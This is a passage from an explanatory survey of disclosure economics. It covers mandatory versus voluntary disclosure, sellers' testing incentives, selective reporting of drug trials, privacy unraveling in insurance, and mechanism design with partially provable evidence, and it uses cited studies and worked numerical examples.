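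Board (2009) showed in *Competition and Disclosure* that competition can prevent disclosure even when proof is free. A firm whose product is almost as good as its rival's may earn more if customers think the product is worse, because the firm can then sell cheaply to people who care little about quality while the rival serves the rest. This reasoning resembles Jin's account of the health insurers. Hotz and Xiao (2006) also found in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that firms may stay silent to avoid a price war. In Board's model, a duty to disclose can increase competition and benefit consumers at the firms' expense.

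Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for two firms whose qualities are initially unknown. A public ranking helps customers choose, but it also makes the products seem less alike, so the firms can charge more. Consumers do best if they learn nothing about which product is better. Whether a disclosure duty helps consumers in markets like these seems to depend on whether it reveals that products are similar or different.

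A disclosure duty can also break up the pools that survive when the buyer has few choices. In Shishkin and colleagues' fixed-price example, this would help the buyer but reduce trade.

The cost of proof is an argument against a disclosure duty. Jovanovic found that sellers already spend too much on proof, and a duty can make them spend more. If disclosure costs 10 and sellers have no use for the good, making every seller prove her quality before selling would lower sellers' average payoff from 42 to 40.5. This is because those with quality between 10 and 20 would have to pay for proof, and those below 10 would give up selling. Whether a duty is worthwhile also depends partly on whose gains count. Levin and colleagues found too much voluntary disclosure when they counted everyone's gains, but too little when they counted only consumers'.

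### How a duty can stop people testing

Sellers often choose whether to obtain evidence. Suppose a plot of land is worth 100 if the ground beneath it is dry and nothing if it is wet. Both are equally likely, and the owner knows no more than the buyers do. She can have the ground tested for 20, and buyers can't see whether she has.

If the law makes her disclose the result, testing gets her 100 or nothing, for an average of 50. She can also get 50 without testing, since buyers will know that a silent owner hasn't tested. So she doesn't spend the 20 on a test, and the buyers learn nothing.

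Now suppose she may keep the result to herself. If buyers expected no tests and paid 50 for untested land, she could test in secret, sell for 100 if the ground was dry, and sell for 50 if it wasn't. She would get 75 on average, and the extra 25 would more than pay for the test. Buyers know every owner will reason this way, so they take silence as a sign of water and pay nothing. An owner who doesn't test gets nothing, while one who tests gets 50 on average, so every owner tests and buyers learn the condition of every plot.

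According to Ali and colleagues' summary of *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), the seller tests and reveals everything when disclosure is voluntary, but doesn't test when it is mandatory. A law requiring disclosure can therefore leave buyers with less information, even though it is meant to inform them.

But the owners in this example would prefer the disclosure duty. They keep 50 under it and only 30 when they are free to stay silent, because then each of them has to pay for a test. They can't avoid that expense by promising not to test, since buyers couldn't check the promise.

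In his lecture notes *Module 13*, Georgiadis gives the gain from testing under voluntary disclosure as the chance of a good result times the difference between the price of an item proven to be good and the price of one whose owner discloses nothing. Here the gain is 25 if nobody else tests and 50 if everyone does. So if the test costs between 25 and 50, there is one equilibrium in which all owners test and another in which none do.

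### What the information is worth

The test in this example moves money from owners of wet land to owners of dry land without creating any value. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, calls information like the test result mere foreknowledge and distinguishes it from information that can raise the value of what is being sold.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, illustrate the second kind with a house that may sit above underground water. An owner who knows the ground is dry can put up an office building, which needs solid foundations. Suppose half of plots are dry, and being able to build offices adds 30 to the value of a plot known to be dry. A test then has a social value of 15, half of 30.

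Under a duty to disclose, an owner who tests gets either 130 or nothing, for an average of 65. That is 15 more than she gets without testing, so she will pay up to 15 for a test, which is also what the test is worth to society. If she may stay silent about the result, she will pay up to 40 if no other owner tests and up to 65 if they all do. The table shows what the average owner keeps when a test costs 20.

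| Extra value of land known to be dry | Social value of a test | Owner's average under a duty | Owner's average with a right to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 (no test) | 30 (test) |
| 30 | 15 | 50 (no test) | 45 (test) |
| 60 | 30 | 60 (test) | 60 (test) |

Shavell therefore concluded that sellers search for information too much when they are allowed to stay silent, and that they should have to disclose what they find. His conclusion depends on the seller having all the bargaining power. If buyers could bargain for half of the extra value that a test makes possible, a seller required to disclose would gain only 7.5 from a test worth 15, and would test too rarely.

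Shavell found, however, that buyers may need the right to keep quiet about what they learn before they will look for socially valuable information. Suppose a farm is worth 50 to its owner, and a mining company can spend 10 on a survey that has a one in five chance of finding minerals that make the land worth 200. If the company must disclose what it finds, the owner will raise his price to 200, so the company won't pay for a survey and the minerals will stay in the ground. If it can keep quiet and buy the land for 50, it gains 150 one time in five, or 30 on average, which is more than the survey costs. But if the company spends the 10 to learn a month early about a railway that will raise the land's value anyway, the money is wasted, and a right to silence encourages such spending.

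American courts make sellers disclose some defects. In 1960, one court held that owners must tell buyers of their house about termite damage. Bar-Gill and Porat argue that Shavell's case for such a duty is weaker when sellers know more than buyers even before testing. Someone who has lived in a house for ten years may suspect that there is water beneath it. If she is fairly sure, she does better not to test, because she can then sell at the price of an average untested house. The new owner won't know that the foundations need protecting. Owners who are fairly sure their ground is dry pay for tests so that buyers don't mistake them for her, even when the result has no practical use.

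In their basic model, mandatory disclosure is the better rule, but voluntary disclosure can be better if, for example, some owners face much higher testing costs than others. They also propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose her findings, but only after the contract is final. She can sell without first revealing bad news, so she is less afraid to test, and the buyer still learns about the water in time to do something about it. The law would have to bar contracts that let buyers cancel because of the findings.

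According to *Exposure to the unexpected*, a discussion paper on contract design, a duty to disclose before signing may make people hide what they learn afterwards, because they can't prove they didn't know it earlier.

Bar-Gill and Porat also point out that a right to silence would have to let the seller lie in reply to a direct question. A buyer can ask, "Did you test, and was it bad news?" If the seller has to answer truthfully, she no longer has a right to silence.

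### Product risks and deliberate ignorance

A seller who must reveal whatever she finds may prefer not to look. Polinsky and Shavell studied this in firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do. The research costs some firms more than others, and customers can't tell whether a silent firm has done any.

If what firms know is held fixed, a duty to disclose leads to better purchases. Customers hear the bad news as well as the good, and they no longer think worse of firms that are silent only because they did no research. But the duty also leads firms to do less research, because they can't hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples showing that either effect can be larger.

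In both, a product costs nothing to make. Before allowing for harm, it is worth $5 to 90 percent of customers and $7 to the rest. It does either $4 or $6 of harm on average. Half of firms can find out which for 20 cents per potential customer, and the other half for $1.

In the first example, four fifths of products cause the lesser harm. The firms with cheap research do it under either rule, so the duty doesn't reduce what they know. Without the duty, a firm that finds $6 of harm keeps quiet and keeps selling to people who value the product at only $5. Society gains 79 cents per potential customer with the duty and 70 cents without it.

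In the second example, only a quarter of products do the lesser harm. Under a duty, research would earn a firm 17.5 cents, less than even the lower research cost of 20 cents, so no firm does it. Most customers then assume the product isn't worth the risk. If firms may keep quiet, research earns them about 22 cents, and those with the lower cost do it. The firms that find only $4 of harm prove it, and the customers who would have stayed away buy the product. Society gains 16.3 cents without the duty and 15 cents with it.

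The disclosure duty's advantage in the first example is much larger than its disadvantage in the second, but these are only two sets of numbers. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple general condition that determines which rule is better.

The problem would disappear if regulators could dictate how much research each firm does, but they can do this only in part. American rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

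Strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, also removes the conflict. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, and the firm's price reflects what it has learned about the damages it will owe. If customers can make the product safer by using it carefully, the firm wants to tell them bad news, because their precautions reduce what it pays.

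### Showing the best of many tests

The sellers discussed so far test at most once. Someone who can test repeatedly can also choose which results to show. Drug companies register some trials in advance, but they usually don't register the further ones they run after a drug is on the market. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) cite the example of Merck, which delayed releasing data from such trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. The law requires companies to report these trials too, but only 40.9 percent of the trials with results due to US regulators in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

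Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, compared a researcher whose effort is visible with one whose effort is hidden. When effort is hidden, readers who expect ten studies and see nine may assume that the tenth went badly. The researcher therefore has to do more studies than she would if readers could count them, and in equilibrium she reveals them all. This leaves her worse off, but the extra research may benefit everyone else. If it does, a duty to disclose would do harm by reducing that research. Henry also found cases where the researcher does hide results, which strengthens the argument for a duty.

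*The Whole Truth?* by Mathijs Janssen makes a similar argument about drug approval. If companies can suppress bad trials, the regulator demands more testing. Approved drugs are no worse on average, and more drugs win approval. The extra approvals can be worth more than the extra testing costs, but only if the typical drug was already close to good enough.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) analyses how a buyer should interpret one favourable test result from a seller who may have run many tests. In an example where half of the products are good, the buyer wants a product only if it has at least a 75 percent chance of being good. If the seller could commit to running a single test and publishing the result, she would choose one that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. Three quarters of the products that pass would be good, and two thirds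 of all products would sell.

Now suppose the seller tests in private and shows only her best result. Half of sellers can run at most one test, a quarter at most two, an eighth at most three, and so on, and the buyer can't tell how many a given seller can run. If they all used the test above, too many bad products would eventually pass. They instead use a stricter test, which passes only a fifth of bad products each time. With retries, a third of bad products still pass. If each seller ran only one test, a pass would mean an 83 percent chance that the product was good, but the buyer allows for retries and puts the chance at 75 percent. He buys, and the seller does exactly as well as if she could commit.

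In Arieli and Stewart's general result, the buyer may believe anything after an unexpected disclosure, even something the evidence rules out. This is hard to accept when the evidence is proof. If the buyer's beliefs must fit the evidence, the seller can still do as well as with commitment, but only under an extra condition. For a seller who wants the same thing whatever the truth is, this condition matches one that Dai and colleagues had found in a closely related model.

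Their condition is that the seller gains nothing from secretly running another test after the planned one. Suppose doctors prescribe none of a drug if its chance of working is below one third, a moderate amount if the chance is between one and two thirds, and a lot if it is higher. If a published trial leaves the chance at one half, the company can run a conclusive trial in secret and publish it only if it shows that the drug works. Doctors who suspect this will trust the first trial less. If the published trial instead puts the chance at three quarters, doctors already prescribe the maximum, so the company has no reason to run another trial and doctors have no reason to suspect one.

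Knowing the number of tests removes the suspicion. If the buyer in Arieli and Stewart's example knew that a seller had run exactly three of the stricter tests, he could insist on seeing all three results. Good products always pass, so a missing result would prove the product was bad. A bad product would pass all three tests less than 1 percent of the time.

Dai and colleagues show that the seller does as well as if she could commit, in every equilibrium, even if the buyer knows only the maximum number of tests she could have run. If the maximum is three, she can prove that she is hiding nothing by showing three results, even if some come from tests she designed to reveal nothing. If the buyer is almost certain of the maximum, there is an equilibrium in which the seller does nearly as well. If he is very unsure of it and she could gain from a secret test, she may do worse in every equilibrium,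 even if she has hidden nothing.

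## Unraveling and privacy

People hold evidence about themselves as well as about the things they sell. A driver may have a record of how hard he brakes, and a job applicant may have a clean drug test. Privacy law has mostly tried to let people decide who gets such data. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argued that this control does little to protect people once others can easily prove good news about themselves, because anyone who stays silent is then assumed to have something bad to hide.

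### Peppet's argument

One of Peppet's examples is Tom Goodwin, an American driver who let his insurer track his speed and driving habits in return for up to 25 percent off his premium. Sharing data from health monitors could earn similar discounts. Job applicants and tenants could already use a website to send employers and landlords a verified criminal record, rental history or drug test.

Because proof has become easier to provide, careful drivers and healthy non-smokers have a reason to share their data if insurers charge them less for doing so.

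Peppet thinks the other conditions for unraveling usually hold too. An insurer knows that drivers know how they drive, and it is sophisticated enough to treat a refusal to disclose as a bad sign.

If all this holds, a careless driver can't keep his habits private. He can refuse the monitor, but his insurer will then charge him as a careless driver. The legal scholar Richard Posner had made this point decades earlier, when there were still few cheap ways to prove such things. By 2011 a company was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León, and one of its executives expected everybody to sign up because opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

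Suppose each of 100 people may need a treatment that costs $10,000. Half have a 10 percent chance of needing it and half have a 30 percent chance. Competing insurers charge what they expect to pay out. If nobody can prove their risk, everyone pays $2,000. If 25 of the low-risk people prove theirs, they pay $1,000 each, and the premium for everyone else rises to $2,333. Once all 50 low-risk people have proved theirs, the premium for the rest reaches $3,000. Insurers then know who is high-risk, even though those people have disclosed nothing.

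### What people lose besides secrecy

Each disclosure in this example changes what insurers believe about somebody else. One of Peppet's students discovered that a classmate was telling every employer she didn't want children in the next five years. The student felt she had to say something similar, whether or not it was true. Privacy scholars usually assume that a voluntary disclosure harms nobody's privacy, but Peppet doubts that a disclosure made under such pressure is really voluntary.

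People also lose insurance against being in the high-risk group. Before they learn their own risk, the people in the example don't know whether they will fall ill or which group they are in. A premium of $2,000 for everyone insures them against both risks. If insurers can see who is in which group, each person instead has an even chance of paying $1,000 or $3,000. The average is the same, but anyone who dislikes risk would rather pay $2,000 for certain.

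The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971. People can't insure against a risk once everyone knows the outcome. If a test showed exactly who would need the treatment, insurers would charge those people the full $10,000, and nobody would be insured against its cost. People could avoid this by buying long-term cover before anyone took the test, but many insurance contracts are short. American car insurers, for example, typically set a new price every six months.

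### The case for disclosure

Disclosure causes this loss of insurance only if low-risk people would otherwise keep paying $2,000. If they would pay at most $1,500, they drop out, the premium rises to $3,000, and half the population has no insurance. If they can prove that their risk is low, they buy cover for $1,000 and gain $500 each, while high-risk people pay $3,000 either way. Even someone who didn't yet know her own risk would prefer disclosure in this market.

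Disclosure also ends a transfer from people with good records to people with bad ones. Peppet quotes the economist George Stigler, who observed that defaulting on a loan or shirking at work becomes a little easier when people are harder to tell apart. People can change how fast they drive but not their genes. Goodwin said the monitor kept him on his "best behavior".

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, measured this effect using data on more than a million customers of an American car insurer from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a monitor into their cars for up to six months. Those who agreed got a small discount, and the insurer later adjusted their premiums based on how they had driven. Jin and Vasserman estimate that drivers were 30 percent safer while the monitor was running. Better driving explained about two thirds of the gap in claims between monitored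 and unmonitored drivers, and the rest came from safer drivers choosing to be monitored.

The programme produced an estimated gain of $13.30 per driver per year compared with a market without monitoring, after subtracting competitors' losses. Safer driving accounted for 64 percent of this gain. The amount of cover that people bought rose by only 0.28 percent. Drivers in these states had to have liability insurance, so low-risk drivers couldn't leave the market, and there was less adverse selection for monitoring to reduce.

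### Does privacy actually unravel?

The car insurer's customers didn't start the unraveling Peppet feared, though they could easily have done so. Only about 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the monitoring, and the insurer didn't raise its prices for the others. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have needed to gain $93 to accept a monitor. This figure covers the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the trouble of making the decision.

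Because many safe drivers refused, refusal was weak evidence of bad driving. In the health example, insurers charge silent people $2,333 instead of $3,000 if half of the low-risk group refuses to disclose. People who refuse because they dislike being watched therefore protect those who refuse because they have something to hide. People who dislike being watched may be fairly common. Benndorf's *Privacy and Economics* describes an experiment in which about five in six participants would sell personal data to a large company, but the rest persistently refused, some passing up as much as €50.

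Other norms can have the same effect. Peppet cites a study of American colleges that let applicants decide whether to submit their SAT scores. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold respectable scores, perhaps because many of them considered the test unfair.

Competition also protected drivers who refused monitoring, because many would have left for a rival if the insurer had charged them more. But until late 2016 it was the only insurer offering monitoring in the three states that Jin and Vasserman used for their price estimates. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, nine of the ten largest American car insurers offer monitoring, and a few smaller ones require it. If more insurers start to penalise refusal, drivers who object will have fewer insurers to choose from.

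Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, tested the argument in a laboratory labour market. In the version in Benndorf's thesis, 204 participants played in groups of six. Each played a worker with a different productivity and could pay 100 to prove it. Workers who paid earned their productivity minus 100. The others each earned the average productivity of those who did not pay.

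In one of the three markets, the workers' productivities were 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607. If everyone stays silent, each worker earns 483. The best worker can earn 507 by paying for proof of their productivity, which starts the unraveling. In the end, only the least productive worker stays silent, and everyone except the best worker earns less than 483.

Theory therefore predicts that five of the six workers, or 83 percent, will disclose. In the experiment, 62 percent disclosed when the instructions used neutral language. When the instructions described productivity as the worker's health and the proof as a health certificate, only 53 percent did. The table gives the rates for all three markets.

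| Market | Predicted | Neutral wording | Health wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little disclosure expected | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| Moderate disclosure expected | 50% | 45% | 36% |
| Much disclosure expected | 83% | 62% | 53% |

Most of the shortfall came from less productive workers. The worker with a productivity of 448 gains by disclosing only if all four more productive workers disclose. Under the health wording, workers in that position disclosed 32 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the most productive worker. They may not have followed the reasoning that far. The effect of the health wording is more surprising, since nobody's real health was at stake.

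Because a formula set the wages, this experiment couldn't test whether employers are suspicious of workers who don't disclose. Benndorf also reports a follow-up with human employers. Workers again disclosed less than predicted, partly because employers competed less fiercely for workers who had proved their productivity.

### Which rules stop the inference from silence

A right to secrecy at least encourages people to get tested, just as it encourages sellers to test their products. Schudy and Utikal (2017), in *Does imperfect data privacy stop people from collecting personal data?*, compared privacy rules in an experiment where people could learn something about themselves, such as a medical result. Almost everyone took the test when the result would stay private, and even when it might leak, but fewer did when another player would automatically see it.

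A legal right to refuse disclosure isn't enough to protect people who stay silent, and a ban on asking doesn't help much either. American employers may not ask job applicants about disabilities, but an applicant without one can volunteer the fact, and employers can then draw conclusions about those who say nothing. Peppet cites a study that found applicants' résumés often include personal details that employers have no right to demand.

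A ban on disclosure stops people from inferring bad news from silence, because those with good news have to stay silent too. American law, for example, forbids banks to publish the results of their official examinations. If sound banks could publish theirs, depositors might withdraw their money from the others. But Peppet thinks it would be unconstitutional to forbid people to describe themselves on a résumé.

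People may also convey the information another way. Some American colleges promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid. Applicants who need it tend not to apply early, because an early offer is binding and they want to compare aid packages. A college can therefore favour richer students by admitting more of those who apply early.

Peppet prefers to ban the use of the information. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results, so a customer gains nothing by showing a good result and pays no more for staying silent. The insurer may still suspect that a silent customer had a bad result, but it can't act on the suspicion. Similarly, when a defendant chooses not to testify, an American judge can tell the jury not to hold it against him. Compliance is easier to check for insurers than for jurors, at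 least where insurers have to file their pricing rules with regulators.

A ban on use has a drawback if low-risk people can leave the market. In the health example, those who would pay no more than $1,500 go uninsured again. People with good records also have reason to oppose such bans, and Congress considered the genetic law for more than a decade before passing it.

Another approach is to limit what people can prove. If nobody can prove a fact, silence about it reveals nothing. Peppet mentions a proposal for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they could not open during their lifetimes. A president would then not look guilty for failing to produce his diary in a scandal.

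Partial limits on what people can prove change who the inference harms. Suppose the health example also has a middle group with a 14 percent risk, the three groups are equal in size, and everyone buys insurance. If people can prove only that their risk is 10 percent, the other two groups both pay $2,200, which protects the high-risk group at the middle group's expense. If people can prove only that their risk is at most 14 percent, the low- and middle-risk groups pay $1,200 and the high-risk group pays $3,000, because being unable to give even this limited proof reveals their risk.

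### When one insurer sets the terms

The insurers in these examples compete. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali and colleagues instead consider a single insurer that sees whatever evidence the customer chooses to show and then offers her terms. They find a wide range of equilibria, so allowing disclosure can leave customers better or worse off than banning it.

A simplified version uses the same three groups and an insurer that sells only full cover. The low-risk group would pay up to $1,500 for it, the middle group $1,900 and the high-risk group $3,800. If nobody can disclose anything, the insurer earns the most by charging $3,800. Only high-risk people buy, and they gain nothing because the price is the most they would pay.

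Now suppose that the low-risk and middle groups can prove that their risk is at most 14 percent, and reveal nothing more. The insurer does best to charge them $1,500, so each customer in the middle group gains $400. But this market has another equilibrium, in which the insurer is sceptical of vague evidence. The insurer then charges middle-group customers $1,900 if they offer a vague proof, and no customer gains from disclosure.

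Disclosure can also harm customers. Suppose only 5 percent of people are high-risk and the rest are split evenly between the other two groups. Without evidence, the insurer covers everyone for $1,500. If it can use evidence and takes silence as a sign of high risk, each group may end up paying the most it is willing to. The middle group then loses $400 each and the high-risk group loses $2,300 each, while the low-risk group gains nothing. All customers would be at least as well off in the equilibrium where they all stay silent and the insurer infers nothing from their silence, but no customer can bring about that equilibrium alone. Ali and colleagues suggest that government agencies, intermediaries or insurers themselves could help customers coordinate on a better equilibrium. A ban on using the evidence would protect customers in this second market, but in the first it would rule out the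 middle group's $400 gain.

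## Designing rules when claims are partly provable

An insurer can't choose which equilibrium it ends up in if it responds to whatever a customer shows. A court, an employer or the parties to a contract may have more control, because they can set a rule in advance for what someone receives for each claim and each document. Economists call such a rule a *mechanism*.

There are too many possible mechanisms to check one by one. The revelation principle narrows the search to mechanisms with honest reports, because one of these can match whatever any other mechanism achieves. Myerson and Satterthwaite used it to cover every way of selling a piano. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credits the first version to Allan Gibbard in 1973.

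The principle assumes that every type can imitate every other. Hard evidence is useful precisely because some types can't.

### Rules that work only if people lie

Green and Laffont (1986) showed in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* that the revelation principle can fail when people can tell some lies but not others. Suppose workers have a skill level of 1, 2 or 3, and anyone can exaggerate by one level without detection. A level 1 worker can claim to be 1 or 2, a level 2 worker can claim to be 2 or 3, and a level 3 worker can only claim to be 3. They all want a bonus, but the employer wants to give it only to levels 2 and 3.

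If the employer wants honest reports, he has to pay workers who claim level 2 as well as those who claim level 3. But then level 1 workers claim to be level 2 and collect the bonus. If he pays only those who claim level 3, level 2 workers claim level 3 and get paid, while level 1 workers can't exaggerate that much. The bonus then goes only to workers at levels 2 and 3, as he intended, but this works only because the level 2 workers lie. No rule that relies on honest reports can achieve the same result.

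Green and Laffont identified the condition that rules out such cases. If *M*(*t*) is the set of claims that type *t* can make, the *nested range condition* requires that

if *s* is in *M*(*t*), then *M*(*s*) is contained in *M*(*t*).

This means anyone who can pass as type *s* can also make every claim type *s* can make. The condition fails for the workers, because level 1 can pass as level 2 and level 2 as level 3, but level 1 can't pass as level 3. When the condition holds, the usual argument works again. If a worker would gain by falsely reporting *s* in a mechanism that relies on honest reports, she could also have gained by making *s*'s claim in the mechanism it replaced. When the condition fails, there are always some preferences and goals for which honest reports aren't enough.

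A seller who can prove any true minimum quality satisfies the condition. If her quality is 70, she can prove "at least 50", and she can also prove any minimum that a seller of quality 50 can prove. The condition is more likely to fail when people can exaggerate a little but not a lot. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggested that the condition may be too restrictive, and found that partial proof can sometimes allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller even when the mechanism isn't truthful.

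Strausz (2017) argued in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* that the principle fails only because this set-up treats a claim and its proof as the same thing. Suppose the employer lets workers report any level, but also tells them what they must then present. Anyone who reports "level 2" must present a claim to be level 3, which only level 2 and level 3 workers can make. Level 2 workers can now report their level honestly and get the bonus. Level 1 workers could also report "level 2", but they couldn't present the required claim. Strausz compares them to a man with $10 who can say he has $20 but can't produce it.

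### Evidence as documents

Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, distinguish talk from evidence. A party can say anything, but her type determines which documents or objects she can show. In their example, an archaeologist who has found a rare coin can show it to a court or hide it. The court can't search every hiding place, so it can't produce the coin itself, but it can base its ruling on whether she does.

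When claims are partly provable, the revelation principle depends on whether people can show all the evidence they have. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) describes an audition with time for only one piece of music. Some pianists can play classical music, some blues, and some both. A pianist who can play both cannot prove it, because whichever piece she plays could also have been played by someone who knows only that style.

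Bull and Watson call evidence *normal* when this problem doesn't arise, meaning that each type has a bundle of evidence such that anyone else who could present it could also present everything else that type has. Evidence is normal whenever people can freely hand over all their documents at once. In the audition, the evidence would be normal if there were time for two pieces.

With normal evidence, the revelation principle holds again in a stronger form. Any achievable outcome can come from a mechanism in which each party reports her type honestly and shows all her evidence. Showing everything rules out as many impostors as possible, so the designer only has to deter types who could present another type's complete evidence and would prefer that type's outcome.

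Whoever designs the rules also needs a way to deter people from showing less evidence than they should, and may not have one. Suppose one type of employee wants to work in Paris and the other wants to work in Rome, but the employer wants to send each to the other city. Each type has a document that proves her type, and both have another document that proves nothing. If an employee shows only the uninformative document, the employer still has to send her to one of the cities, so the type who prefers that city will hide her proof. If he could fine or dismiss people who show too little, both types would show their proof.

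### When there isn't time to show everything

Suppose the audition's organisers want to pay $1 to pianists who can play both styles and nothing to the others. They can ask each pianist what she can play. If she says "both", they toss a coin to choose the style, pay her $1 if she can play it, and fine her $10 if she can't. A pianist who knows only one style would lose $4.50 on average by claiming both, so she tells the truth. A pianist who knows both plays only one piece, but her willingness to take the test proves she could have played the other.

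Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, were the first to notice that random requests can help in this way. In this example, any fine above $1 would deter someone who knows only one style from claiming both. If the organisers can't impose fines, she loses nothing by claiming both and gets the $1 half the time. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that large fines are unnatural in many settings.

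The order in which people speak can matter too. Suppose a tenant owes his landlord a fee unless he has repaired both the roof and the boiler. He has repaired at least one and has a receipt for each repair he made, but the court will look at only one receipt. Both parties know what he did. If they submit their cases at the same time, a tenant who did both repairs might send the roof receipt while the landlord claims that he repaired only the roof. The court can't tell which of them is lying.

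The court can solve this by making the landlord speak first. If he falsely says that the tenant repaired only the roof or only the boiler, the tenant shows the receipt for the other repair. The landlord gains nothing from either lie, so he may as well tell the truth. This example is adapted from Bull and Watson, who proved that the order doesn't matter when evidence is normal. When it isn't, they showed that three steps are always enough. The parties report their types privately, the court sends each of them a private message, and they then present their evidence.

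Raymond Deneckere and Sergei Severinov studied people who can send only one document at a time but have many rounds to send them. According to Bull and Watson, they found that anything achievable in this setting can be achieved by having the sender announce her type and then send all her documents, one after another. A limit on how much someone can send at once therefore matters only if the process ends before she can send everything, as it does at the audition.

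### When several people know the facts

A mechanism may have a good equilibrium and several bad ones. Some researchers therefore ask what a planner can achieve in every equilibrium, usually assuming that the parties all know the facts and the planner doesn't. If the parties have the same preferences and evidence in two situations, they face the same game in both, and the planner can't reliably make the outcomes differ. Without receipts, for example, the landlord would always want the fee and the tenant would never want to pay it, so no court could make the fee depend on the repairs.

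In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) showed how evidence widens the range of outcomes a planner can achieve. They also covered evidence that can be faked but is harder to produce when it is false. In *Implementation with Partial Provability*, Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) found that a planner who can use small payments, and who faces at least three parties, can achieve any rule that distinguishes only between situations in which somebody's evidence differs. The payments can reward a party for exposing a false account that the others agree on. In equilibrium nobody gives a false account, so the planner never makes these payments.

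### Does the rule-maker have to keep his word?

So far, the rule-maker has been able to commit to a rule, but many bargainers can't. A buyer might announce that he will pay nothing for goods without proof, then find that an unproven good is worth buying.

Suppose again that three quarters of sellers have free evidence of their quality, and that the buyer wants his price to be as close to the true quality as possible. Without commitment, he pays silent sellers 33.3. If he instead committed to paying silent sellers nothing, every seller with evidence would disclose it, but the quarter without any would get 0 for goods worth 50 on average. The average squared error in his price would rise from 370 to 833.

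Smaller changes to the price don't help either. A seller whose quality is exactly 33.3 gets the same price whether she discloses or not, so if a slightly different price changes her decision, the buyer's error barely changes. A small change would therefore help only if the new price were a better fit for the sellers who are already silent. But the best price for them is their average quality, which is what he would pay without committing to anything.

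Glazer and Rubinstein reached a similar conclusion for a listener who can only accept or refuse a request, and a speaker who always wants him to accept. Suppose an applicant has two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and deserves to be accepted if they add up to at least 100. The listener can see only one of them. The best cut-off is 66.7, with the listener accepting anyone who can show a score at least that high. This wrongly accepts 11 percent of applicants and wrongly rejects 6 percent.

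The listener would follow this rule even if he hadn't promised to. Applicants show him their higher score. If it is 66.7, the other score could be anything from 0 to 66.7, and the applicant deserves to be accepted if it is at least 33.3, so the chance of that is one half. The chance is better than even if the higher score is above 66.7, and worse if it is below. In a second paper, *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), Glazer and Rubinstein let the speaker choose what to show and proved that there is always a best rule that involves no randomness.

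### Leaning towards the truth

These results show that one equilibrium is as good for the receiver as commitment, but the same game may have worse equilibria. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) illustrates this with a dean who wants to pay each professor what he is worth, while the professors want as much as they can get. Some professors have a letter accepting a paper and some have a letter rejecting one, and they can hide either.

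| Professor's evidence | Share of professors | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60 |
| Rejection only | 25% | 30 |
| Acceptance only | 20% | 102 |
| Both | 5% | 42 |

In the sensible equilibrium, professors with an acceptance letter show it and hide any rejection. The dean pays 90 to professors who show an acceptance and 50 to the rest, the average value of each group. Commitment wouldn't help him. To make professors reveal a rejection, he would have to pay them at least as much as he pays those who show nothing. But professors with only a rejection are worth less than those with no evidence, so he does best to pay both groups the same.

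In another equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60. If a professor unexpectedly produces an acceptance letter, the dean suspects that he is hiding a rejection and is worth only 42. This belief is consistent with the evidence but hard to justify, since four out of five professors with an acceptance have no rejection to hide.

Hart and colleagues exclude this equilibrium with two assumptions that slightly favor telling the whole truth. A professor who would earn the same either way reveals everything, and every professor has a very small chance of revealing everything for no strategic reason. An unexpected acceptance letter therefore most likely comes from someone with nothing else to show. The dean has to offer 102 for it, so the silence is no longer an equilibrium. Hart and colleagues call equilibria that survive this test *truth-leaning*.

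They proved that all truth-leaning equilibria give the same payoffs, which are also those of the best rule the dean could commit to. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The sender wants the highest possible reward, whatever his type.
- He can reveal all his evidence, and if he can pass as someone with less, he can also make any claim that person could make.
- Whatever the receiver believes, there is one reward he likes best, and he likes others less the further they are from it.

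Hart and colleagues give examples in which the result fails when any one of these is missing. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) gives another reason to expect the same outcome. Except in special cases, that outcome is the only one that survives when groups of sender types can change their messages together.

Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to a defendant's right to remain silent. American courts may not hold silence against him, but police in England, under a 1994 law, warn suspects that it may harm their defence if they fail to mention something they later rely on. Under the best rule in the model, the court draws the same inferences from silence as a Bayesian judge would, so Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw them. But they assume that the court cares only about matching the punishment to the crime. Someone who defends the right because it discourages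 police from coercing suspects could accept the theorem and still reject the conclusion.

### Choosing among several candidates

In 2019, Ben-Porath and colleagues extended the result to a rule-maker who faces several people with evidence. Suppose a dean has one post to give to one of three departments. They all want it, and no money can change hands. The value of giving the post to each department is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The chance that a department has proof of its own value is 50 percent for history, 75 percent for physics and 90 percent for law.

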